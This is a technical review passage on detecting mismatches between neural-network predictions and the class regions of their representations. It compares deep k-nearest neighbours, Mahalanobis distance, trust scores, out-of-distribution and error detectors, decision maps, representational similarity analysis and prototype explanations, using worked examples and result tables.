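A raw count is hard to interpret, since some tasks have messier neighbourhoods than others. The method therefore calculates the same count for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training, using their true labels. If $A$ is the list of calibration counts, then

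$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

is the share of calibration examples that fit their own label no better than $x$ fits $j$. Deep k-nearest neighbours predicts the label with the largest $p_j$, and this largest value is the prediction's credibility. (Papernot and McDaniel also define confidence, as one minus the second-largest $p_j$.)

Suppose the method finds 10 neighbours in each of three layers, and 2, 6 and 9 of them have labels other than the predicted one. The nonconformity is the total, 17. If 4 of 200 calibration inputs score at least 17, the credibility is 4/200 = 0.02, so the prediction has very little support in the training data.

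This assumes that the 17 neighbours whose labels differ from the network's prediction belong to several classes. If all 17 were from class B, B's nonconformity would be only 13, and the method would normally predict B instead. The credibility would then describe B and might be fairly high. To detect the mismatch, one would therefore calculate $p_j$ for the label that the network's own head predicted, where $p_j$ is still 0.02.

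Summing the counts across layers also hides where the neighbours disagree with the label. Counts of 9, 6 and 2 have the same total as 2, 6 and 9, but the first sequence is normal for an input, because early layers have often not yet separated the classes. In the second, the neighbours stop agreeing with the label just before the head. Testing for a mismatch at the last layer therefore requires that layer's count on its own.

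Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). They used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. Replacing the head with neighbours hardly affected accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB. They then gave the digit networks images that did not belong to the task, or rotated the test images by 45 degrees:

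| Training data | Test images | Average credibility | Average softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is lower in every row, but the two columns are on different scales. With ten classes, the largest softmax probability is always at least 10%, while credibility can fall to zero.

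The results on adversarial images are more relevant to mismatches, because the head and the neighbours often chose different classes for these images. The table gives the accuracy of each on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack and from the basic iterative method, which changes the pixels in many small steps. The last column subtracts the head's accuracy from the neighbours' to give the minimum share of images on which the neighbours were right and the head was wrong. For example, if the neighbours were right on 94.4% of images and the head on 0.7%, the minimum is 93.7%.

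| Data | Attack | Network correct | Neighbours correct | Only neighbours correct, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| GTSRB | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% | 71.5% |
| MNIST | Iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| SVHN | Iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| GTSRB | Iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% | 7.1% |

In these mismatches only the label changed, as with the untargeted label attack in Massoli and colleagues' face experiment. They depend heavily on the attack. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the iterative method adds some features of the wrong class to the image, which would shift its neighbours towards that class as well as changing the label. The vote also pools all the layers, including early ones where a slightly altered image keeps most of its old neighbours, so the figures overstate how often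 the last layer and the head disagreed.

The method did less well in later tests as a defence against attackers. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found that rejecting every MNIST image with a credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean images to 91.15% and still let through 28% to 43% of the images made to fool the method. They still considered credibility more robust than a softmax score. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, reply that an attack on the method should count as successful only if the image also receives high credibility. A test of occlusion masks involves no attacker, so this weakness matters less here than the loss of clean accuracy, which shows that many ordinary images also have poorly matching neighbours.

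Papernot and McDaniel also present the neighbours as an explanation. A ResNet labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten neighbours they showed from the last hidden layer were basketball players, seven of them black and three white, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped the football out, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players. They conclude that the ball contributed to the first label, in addition to skin colour. But they took the neighbours only from training images of the predicted class, and a test for mismatches has to search every class so that it can find neighbours whose labels differ from the prediction.

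### Mahalanobis distance

Neighbours and class means both depend on the chosen distance. Mahalanobis distance removes one part of that dependence by measuring distance relative to how much the training examples vary. In the form that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out, the squared distance from an input's representation to the mean of class $c$ is

$$d_c(x) = (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c), \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_j (h(x_j)-\mu_{y_j})(h(x_j)-\mu_{y_j})^\top .$$

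The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how far training examples typically lie from their own class mean in each direction. A move of 6 units therefore matters much more in a direction where examples of the same class rarely differ by even 1 unit than in one where they often differ by 6.

Now multiply every representation by an invertible matrix $D$, as Cain did. The means become $D\mu_c$, and a covariance recomputed from the new representations is $D\Sigma D^\top$. The new squared distance is

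$$(h-\mu_c)^\top D^\top \,(D^\top)^{-1}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,D^{-1}\, D\,(h-\mu_c) = (h-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu_c),$$

because each $D$ cancels with its inverse. The distances stay the same, and so does the nearest class mean. This fails if the analyst keeps the old $\Sigma$.

In the worked example, dividing $z_3$ by 6 changed the class region of (4, 1, 6) from B to A. Suppose that examples within a class have a variance of 1 along $z_1$ and $z_2$ and 36 along $z_3$, with no correlations. The Mahalanobis distances from (4, 1, 6) are then 1.41 to A's mean and 5.00 to B's, both before and after the division, so there is no mismatch in either case. If the variance along $z_3$ is 1 instead, the distances are 6.08 and 5.00, and there is a mismatch both before and after the division. Whether this method finds a mismatch therefore depends on the spread of the training data, not on the units.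 Measuring distance relative to the spread within classes is still a choice, and the network's outputs do not show whether it is the right one.

A unit that never responds to any training image has zero variance, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. One remedy, used in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), is to add a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it. This breaks the invariance, so the units of measurement affect the distance again, though less than they affect plain Euclidean distance. In the example with a variance of 36 and $\lambda = 1$, a difference of 6 along $z_3$ adds 36/37 = 0.97 to the squared distance. After dividing $z_3$ by 6, the same difference adds 1/2 = 0.50.

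Each class could also have its own covariance matrix, which would suit classes with different shapes but requires more data. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) reports that this made detection much worse on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. The same paper converts the distance at each layer into a p-value and combines the p-values across layers, which keeps the false alarm rate at a chosen level without any examples of unfamiliar inputs. This would be useful in the third step of the procedure.

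### The trust score

The trust score compares the predicted class directly with the training examples around an input. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}} .$$

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example. A share of the examples in sparse areas can be discarded first, since they may be outliers. A score below 1 means that another class is nearer than the predicted one, which is a mismatch under the nearest-neighbour rule. Jiang and colleagues note that the distances can come from the raw input or from any layer, and that class means can replace the examples.

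In the worked example, the trust score computed with class means is 3.74/4.69 = 0.80 for (2, 3, 3) and 6.40/3.61 = 1.77 for (2, 3, 0), although the two points have the same logits. The score has the same dependence on distance unless one uses Mahalanobis distances in the ratio.

Their main theorem compares the prediction with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label given the input. If being clearly nearer to a class always makes that class more probable, and there are enough training data, then a low enough trust score means that the two predictions differ, and a high enough score means that they agree. This is weaker than detecting errors, because the Bayes-optimal classifier can also be wrong. If 60% of blurry photographs of a certain kind show dogs and 40% show wolves, the Bayes-optimal prediction is "dog" for all of them, so a high trust score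 for "dog" does not rule out a wolf.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the score could identify errors in practice. On five small tabular datasets, with three kinds of classifier, it identified both wrong and right predictions more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with convolutional networks that were 93.6% to 99.1% accurate, the score offered little or no improvement. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

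We would expect this result if neural collapse has made the head's prediction mostly match the nearest class on ordinary test images, because the distances would then repeat information already in the outputs. The result is mild evidence that clean images seldom produce mismatches that also signal errors, but it doesn't show what happens with masked copies.

### Errors, off-distribution inputs and mismatches

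Three separate problems can occur: the predicted label is wrong, the input is unlike the training data, or the predicted label doesn't match the class region. In the table below, every input truly belongs to class A of the worked example, distances are Euclidean, and an input counts as off-distribution if it is more than 3 from both class means.

| Representation | Predicted class | Nearest mean | Error | Off-distribution | Mismatch |
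|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | A | A, at 1.00 | No | No | No |
| (0, 4, 5) | B | B, at 1.00 | Yes | No | No |
| (10, 0, 0) | A | A, at 6.00 | No | Yes | No |
| (1.7, 3.2, 6) | A | B, at 1.88 | No | No | Yes |
| (2, 3, 3) | A | B, at 3.74 | No | Yes | Yes |

A flag on (1.7, 3.2, 6) would count as a false alarm on an error-detection benchmark, because the label is right. It would also count as a false alarm on a benchmark for off-distribution detection, because the representation looks like a typical B. Most published detectors have been tested only on these two kinds of benchmark, so their scores are at best indirect evidence of how well they would find mismatches.

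Neighbours can also disagree with a label for a fourth reason, that a person labelled the data wrongly. Papernot and McDaniel searched their test sets for images where deep k-nearest neighbours gave high credibility to a class other than the recorded one. They found several with wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a handwritten 4 recorded as a 9. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) measured how well neighbours find such labels. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.83 for labels changed at random but only 0.51 for confusions between similar classes. These results concern wrong labels rather than mismatches, but a masked image may well drift towards a similar class, so the lower figure is more worrying for a neighbour-based test.

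*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) merges an input's neighbourhood and the classifier's output into one trust value. Merging them can improve error detection but make mismatches harder to detect, because a mismatch test measures how much the two disagree and so needs them kept separate.

### Detecting off-distribution inputs

Kim and Yoon start from a pattern in the Mahalanobis distances to all the classes. A familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar one is fairly far from all of them. Suppose there are ten classes. If the squared distances are 1 for the nearest class and 10 for each of the others, their variance is 7.29. If the nearest is 7 instead, it is 0.81. MahaVar therefore adds the variance to the usual score,

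$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + a\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big],$$

where $a$ sets the weight of the variance and a high score marks a familiar input. Before measuring distances, it divides each representation by its length, as an earlier method called Mahalanobis++ does.

They tested it under the rules of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes how OpenOOD distinguishes unfamiliar images close to the training classes from ones far away. In the table, AUROC is the percentage chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to let 95% of familiar ones through. The ImageNet figures are averages over a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers.

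| Detector | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet missed | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 missed | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 80.8 | 66.4% | 89.9 | 51.3% | 78.7 | 79.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.4 | 63.1% | 91.8 | 45.7% | 78.4 | 78.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.2 | 62.9% | 88.1 | 66.5% | 66.9 | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.8 | 47.4% | 90.8 | 49.6% | 82.8 | 70.3% |
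| MahaVar | 88.6 | 44.7% | 91.1 | 45.6% | 83.8 | 68.0% |

In the main comparison, MahaVar had the best averages on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the energy score, which is computed from the logits alone, missed fewer unfamiliar images (39.8%) than MahaVar did. The variance helped only when combined with the smallest distance. On its own, it reached an AUROC of just 59.9 on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, dividing each representation by its length or adding the variance gave most of the improvement over plain Mahalanobis distance, with either change alone raising the AUROC from 80.2 to about 87. But a representation's length depends on its coordinates, so the division gives up the invariance to changes of coordinates that made Mahalanobis distance attractive, and so far no method combines that invariance with the better detection.

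All of these methods still miss many of the images they should flag. Even MahaVar missed 75.9% of the images in the hardest ImageNet collection, whose classes resemble ImageNet's, and 16.1% of the plant photographs in the easiest one. None of the collections contains photographs with grey patches, so it is unclear what share of masked copies MahaVar would miss.

MahaVar calculates the distance to every class mean, so one extra line of code comparing the nearest class with the predicted label could reveal mismatches. The published score keeps the smallest distance but not which class it belongs to. An image in the position of (1.7, 3.2, 6) would therefore pass as a familiar B even though the head predicted A. The theory behind the method doesn't address such mismatches either, because Kim and Yoon assume that familiar images cluster around evenly spaced class means and deliberately leave out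 the parts of neural collapse that concern the head.

A detector can apparently do well on such benchmarks by measuring how unusual a representation is, without locating it in the region of any class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) compared the usual score with one that ignores classes in detecting adversarial images. For a DenseNet under the Carlini–Wagner attack, ignoring the classes lowered the AUROC only from 84.9 to 82.3 on CIFAR-10, from 82.7 to 81.6 on CIFAR-100 and from 96.5 to 95.0 on SVHN.

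### Detecting errors

Liu and colleagues (2026) use neural collapse to decide which test inputs people should check first. Their method, NCIP, selects 30 copies of the network, saved at different points in training, whose head weights differ in how evenly they are spaced. It measures how much the predicted probabilities for an input vary between those copies and the final network, and adds a term for a small gap between the final network's two largest probabilities. Inputs with unstable predictions and narrow gaps come first.

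The score in the next table is 1 if every error comes before every correct prediction. DSA is an older method that compares distances to the activations of training examples in the predicted class and in other classes.

| Data and network | Random order | Largest probability | DSA | NCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.528 | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.519 | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
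| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.561 | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.904 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 0.574 | 0.725 | 0.728 | 0.844 |
| News topics, convolutional network | 0.507 | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.879 |

NCIP outperformed the largest probability on 13 of the 14 combinations of dataset and network that Liu and colleagues tested. On adversarial images, its average score of 0.937 was second to the 0.946 of a method that learns from how predictions change during training.

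It is less clear how much of this is due to neural collapse. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the variation between copies scored 0.952 on its own, the same as the full method. Selecting copies by their head weights helped more on CIFAR-100. With a DenseNet, the variation alone found 260 distinct kinds of error among the first 5% of inputs, and adding the selection raised that to 350.

NCIP uses only output probabilities and the head's weights, so it can show that a label is unstable but cannot locate the representation or show which class's examples are nearby. DSA does use activations, measuring distances to training examples, but it was about as good at finding errors as the largest probability, which the network outputs anyway. DSA beat the largest probability on 6 of the 14 combinations, never by more than 0.005.

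Researchers have compared layers directly for SafetyCage, a family of error detectors. Johnsen and Remonato (2024) introduced the first version in *SafetyCage* and found it effective when the classifier was well trained. The newer version, from *SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025), records the activations of correctly and wrongly classified examples for each class and layer. It then looks for the direction in which the two groups differ most by Wasserstein distance, roughly the effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. A new input's position along that direction gives a p-value for deciding whether to accept the predicted class.

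In *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer of a small MNIST network that was 97% accurate. They set the threshold on data the classifier had not been trained on. They judged detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing, rather than by accuracy, because a detector that never flags anything would be highly accurate on a classifier that is rarely wrong. The detector scored 0.48 and flagged 2.61% of 1,000 test images. These figures imply that roughly half of its flags were correct and that it caught roughly half of the errors. Two other detectors, which use only output probabilities, scored 0.45 on heart-disease records and 0.38 on film reviews, but the tasks are too different for these scores to rank the methods.

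In the SPARDACUS study, the output layer was the most useful for detecting errors, and adding earlier layers did not necessarily help. This finding deserves considerable weight because the method was designed to exploit hidden layers. It also fits the weak results of DSA and of the trust score on images. If inputs represented in another class's region were often misclassified without any sign in the outputs, the hidden layers should have improved detection. For the models and datasets in these studies, they mostly did not. Someone who only wants to catch misclassifications can reasonably start with the outputs and not examine the representation.

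The same advice would be a mistake for mismatches, because inputs with identical logits, such as (2, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 0), can lie in different class regions.

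## Tests of embedding and decision-boundary analyses

An analysis that places (2, 3, 3) in B's class region is useful only if it is sound. Analysts can't visualize a vector with hundreds of coordinates, so they simplify it, and the simplification can go wrong without any sign in the result.

### Neighbours on a map

The most common simplification is a two-dimensional map, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points on a plane to match those links as closely as possible. t-SNE also prioritises keeping neighbours together.

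A two-dimensional map can't always preserve the distances in a network's representation. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, all the class means are equally far from one another, but at most three points on a plane can be equally far apart. Any two-dimensional map of that network will therefore show some classes as closer together than others, although the representation contains no such difference.

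Maps can also put distant points close together or nearby points far apart. If a map of the worked example drops $z_3$, then (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 6) land on the same spot, although they are 6 apart. World maps often have the opposite error, with Alaska and eastern Siberia at opposite edges. A masked image that appears among the cats on a t-SNE plot may therefore have few cats near it in the full space, or many nearby cats that the plot shows elsewhere.

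### Decision maps

A decision map aims to show the boundary as well as the points. The analyst projects the data onto a plane with a function $P$, then trains an inverse projection $P^{-1}$ to turn locations on the plane back into full inputs, by minimising

$$\lVert P^{-1}(P(x)) - x\rVert$$

over the data. For each pixel $p$ of the map, the analyst runs the classifier $f$ on the artificial input $P^{-1}(p)$ and colours the pixel according to the predicted class. Most pixels correspond to no real example, so most of the map's colours come from the classifier's response to invented inputs.

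Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, tested which part of the data space decision maps cover, using three techniques called DBM, SDBM and DeepView. They trained six kinds of classifier on three measurements of 100 iris flowers, so that they could draw the entire three-dimensional space and colour it by predicted class. Each map covered a single curved sheet running through that space. It showed the classifier's boundary only where the sheet crossed it, and gave no information about the rest of the space. A decision tree assigned one class to two separate blocks of the space, but only DBM's map showed both.

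For data with more dimensions, they took the 120 nearest neighbours of each point and counted how many principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance. They did this for the original data and again after sending the data to the plane and back:

| Data | Original | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters, 10 dimensions | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| Synthetic clusters, 100 dimensions | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
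| Smartphone movement data | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| MNIST | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

The count for the map's pixels was exactly 2 almost everywhere with DBM and SDBM, and averaged 2.20 with DeepView. Where DeepView's count was higher, it fell to about 2 on zooming in, so DeepView also produces a sheet, though a more crumpled one.

The output of $P^{-1}$ need not be a sheet just because its input has only two coordinates. Wang and Telea point out that some functions, such as space-filling curves, fill a higher-dimensional space from a lower-dimensional one, but the existing inverse projections evidently don't behave like that. A sharper picture only adds points on the same sheet. In later work, Wang and Telea let the user move the sheet through the data space. *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* also reports that smoother sheets fit the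 data points less well.

A decision map can still give a rough idea of whether a boundary is smooth or jagged. But two regions that touch on the map may be separate elsewhere, and the distance from a point to the coloured edge is not its distance to the boundary. With a linear head, the logits and the head's weights determine a point's distance to the boundary exactly.

### Maps drawn from Shapley values

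*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) combines decision maps with input-space explanations. It calculates approximate Shapley values for every feature of every image, and uses t-SNE to project these lists of scores instead of the images. The inverse projection still turns each pixel of the map into an image, so the classifier can colour the map as before. Two pictures of the digit 2 in different colours may be far apart as images but have similar scores, and so land close together on the map.

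They measured map accuracy, the share of images that land on a pixel of their own predicted class:

| Data | Classifier's accuracy | Map from images | Map from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The new map was much better on house numbers. The ordinary map broke into tiny islands that wrongly made the classifier look bad, while the new one had compact zones. In the new map, the digits 3 and 7 each had several zones, for bright digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on bright ones. Calculating the scores for house numbers took about 21 hours. On the other two datasets, the new map was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

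Watkin and colleagues then retrained the classifier after applying an edge filter only to the images of 3s and 7s, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. This increase is hard to interpret because, if they also filtered the test images by their true class, the filter itself would have revealed the class.

On the CIFAR-10 classes, the inverse projection produced images that did not resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues consider this an advantage because the map then shows the classifier's behaviour farther from the data. But such images, like photographs covered in grey squares, are off-distribution.

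Shapley values describe only the output, so ShapDBM can't reveal a prediction-representation mismatch either. It gives a better picture of the outputs.

### Similar geometry from different features

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brains with neural networks. RSA measures the distance between every pair of inputs within each system's representation, then correlates the two sets of distances, without using any maps. A high score means that inputs far apart in one system tend to be far apart in the other.

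In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built networks that get high similarity scores for the wrong reason. They trained one VGG-16 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on copies with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the class. They chose the ten positions so that classes far apart in the first network's representation had pixels far apart in the image.

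The second network learned to rely on the pixel. It classified test images perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel's positions were unrelated or inversely related to the ordinary network's distances.

They repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch matched the monkeys' representation as closely as a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the unaltered pictures did.

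Pixels are unlikely to fall in such convenient positions by accident. Dujmović and colleagues respond that real categories can have a similar effect because they are nested. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so a network that uses texture and one that uses shape could arrange the classes in much the same way. This argument is plausible, and it makes a high RSA score weak evidence that two systems use the same features.

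The pixel network would probably also pass a test for mismatches between its predictions and class regions, because it separates the classes perfectly. Occlusion, an input-space explanation, is the better tool here because removing the pixel would change about nine in ten predictions, which should quickly reveal the network's reliance on it.

### Features that take up little of the representation

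An analysis can also overlook a feature that the network computes perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to answer two independent questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. After training, the network computed both answers from the same last hidden layer and made no errors on new inputs.

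They then tried to predict the representation from each answer alone. With $\hat h_f(x_i)$ as the prediction from answer $f$ and $\bar h$ as the average representation, the share of variance that the answer explains is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h(x_i) - \hat h_f(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h(x_i) - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The easy answer explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*.

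These shares affect the distances between inputs. If a yes-or-no answer divides the inputs evenly and explains a share $r$ of the variance, then the average squared distance between inputs with different answers is $(1+r)/(1-r)$ times the average for inputs with the same answer. This ratio is 3 for a share of 50% but only 1.11 for 5%. An input's nearest neighbours will therefore tend to have the same easy answer, but may often differ on the hard one. A vote among neighbours on the hard answer could then produce many mismatches in a network that answers every question correctly. Mahalanobis distance should reduce this problem, because it gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within each hard class, including the direction of the easy answer.

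Simplifying the representation makes the problem worse. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still answered the easy question perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard question stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions. t-SNE maps showed the hard answer somewhat better, but with networks trained on enough easy questions, it was difficult to find there too.

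RSA can mislead for the same reason. With both Euclidean and cosine distance, two networks trained on the same hard questions could look less similar to each other than to a network trained only on easy ones.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard question first reduced the bias but did not remove it. Another part arises because a hard answer can be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less of the representation than common ones.

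The bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. For pictures of single objects, colour dominated the representations of plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated those of ResNets, even though colour was still easiest for them to learn. The bias also varied by layer. In transformers trained on nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, but a simpler feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most just before the output.

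These differences in variance are real properties of the representation, so "bias" is arguably the wrong word for them. A plot dominated by the easy feature shows them accurately. But a feature with little variance can still matter a lot to the computation. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation can be exactly right while its intermediate states look like noise.

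### Prototypes that don't settle the prediction

Prototype networks build an embedding analysis into the classifier. Training selects patches of training images, called prototypes, as typical of a class. For a new image, the network compares the representation of each patch with every prototype and keeps each prototype's highest similarity. A linear head turns these similarities, called activations, into class scores. The explanation shows the user the prototypes with the highest activations.

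Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show with a made-up example why this may not be enough. A network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
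| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal beak prototype has the highest activation in both images, so an explanation that shows only the most active prototype is the same for both. But the network classifies image 1 as a royal penguin, with scores of 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, and image 2 as an emperor, with scores of 115 for royal and 137 for emperor.

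An abductive latent explanation has to meet a stricter condition. It is a set of facts $\phi$ about the representation that guarantees the predicted class $c$:

$$\text{for every input } x,\quad \phi(h(x)) \Rightarrow \text{the network predicts } c .$$

One way to check this is to calculate the worst case. If the explanation lists the prototypes with the highest activations, every unlisted activation must lie between 0 and the lowest listed one. Each unlisted activation is set to whichever end of that range favours the rival class more. With only the royal beak listed, at 8, the worst case for image 1 is 216 for emperor against 120 for royal, so the prediction isn't guaranteed. Adding the emperor neck patch, at 3, limits the other three activations to at most 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor against 95 for royal, so the prediction is guaranteed. The neck patch is evidence for the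 wrong species, but the explanation has to include it to rule out stronger evidence for that species.

Real networks need many more prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained networks that started with ten prototypes per class and counted how many of the top prototypes it took to guarantee a prediction. The average was 8.8 on MNIST, 24.9 for cars, 41.4 on CIFAR-10, 239.3 for bird species and 896.6 on CIFAR-100. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones. For cars, the average was 140.6 for wrong predictions and 12.3 for correct ones.

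They also tried a method based on the triangle inequality, which uses the distance from a patch to one prototype to limit its possible distances to the others. This method needed an average of only 6.6 pairs of patches and prototypes to explain correct predictions on CIFAR-10, but for wrong predictions on the birds it needed all 98,000 possible pairs, so the explanation didn't single out any of them.

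Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations with the usual ten prototypes are misleading for these networks, but the averages don't quite show that. Correctly classified cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so many individual predictions may have needed ten or fewer. Like noise added to activations, the guarantee also covers combinations of activations that no photograph would produce, so fewer prototypes might be enough for realistic images.

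Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. These are the average numbers of top prototypes they needed:

| Network | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, Euclidean distance | 199 | 314 |
| TesNet, cosine similarity | 295 | 58 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 95 |
| PIP-Net, each coordinate is a prototype | 135 | 18 |

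PIP-Net's training encourages a head with few non-zero weights and no negative ones, so fewer prototypes can affect each class. Its predictions for birds used 18 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 38, so some must have used far more. A person might manage to look through 18 prototypes but could hardly look through 314.

### When neighbours disagree with the label

When an item's neighbours belong to another class, either the label or the representation may be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *KG-Neighbor* illustrates this with titles of programming questions from Stack Overflow. In each case below, all 15 neighbours on a UMAP map belonged to a class other than the title's recorded class. GPT-5.4 judged separately whether the text supported each class, without seeing the map.

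| Title | Recorded class | Neighbours' class | Class that the text supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reading java .properties file from bash" | bash | spring | Recorded |
| "Trying to get rsync to copy files back to svn" | osx | svn | Neighbours' |
| "DB backup problem with Spring/Hibernate" | spring | hibernate | Both |
| "How come it is so expensive?" | ajax | magento | Neither |

In all four rows, none of the neighbours have the item's recorded label, but only the first row suggests that the item is in the wrong place.

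Disagreement can also be too common to single out particular items. With embeddings from BERT-base, an older language model with no extra training for this task, more than 60% of the 20,000 titles disagreed with their neighbours on the map. The study therefore left this combination out of its analysis of disagreements. In the other combinations of dataset and encoder, it moved items closer together if they shared facts extracted from their content. This mostly reduced the number of disagreements, most clearly among items like the first one in the table, but didn't remove them all.

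These are recorded labels. To check a mismatch, one would compare the neighbours' class with the network's prediction and read the text to see which is correct. If the neighbours' class is correct, the prediction is an error that a vote among neighbours would have avoided. If the predicted class is correct, the head reached the right answer from a representation surrounded by those of another class. Neither result shows that the mismatch was a false alarm, because an input's content doesn't determine how a network represents it.

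### Checks for an embedding analysis

Distances and neighbours should come from the full representation, with maps used only as illustrations. In *k\* Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) offer a simple summary without a map. For each example, they rank all the others by distance and record the position of the first one with a different label. If the six nearest examples share its label and the seventh doesn't, the value is 7. Mostly low values within a class suggest that the class is broken into fragments, and mostly high values suggest a single cluster. Ranks discard the distances themselves, so one would still need to check whether a masked image is far from every other example.

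The result should also hold for more than one distance measure, since even rescaling a coordinate that the head ignores can move an input into another class region. Comparing Euclidean and cosine distance is a fairly weak test, because both gave misleading results in much the same way in Lampinen and colleagues' similarity analysis. Mahalanobis distance is a better choice for the second measure. Repeating the analysis at several layers shows whether a finding is specific to one layer, as the dominance of nesting depth was.

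The most informative check is to change the representations and see whether the network's answers change. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) calculated the difference between the average representations for "yes" and "no" answers to one question, then added a multiple of it to the representation of every test input, or subtracted one. This could reverse the network's answer to that question for every input without changing any answer to the other question. Reversing the answers to the harder question took a smaller multiple than reversing those to the easier one. A direction that explained about 5% of the variance therefore completely controlled one of the two outputs, which a plot of the main directions would not have suggested.

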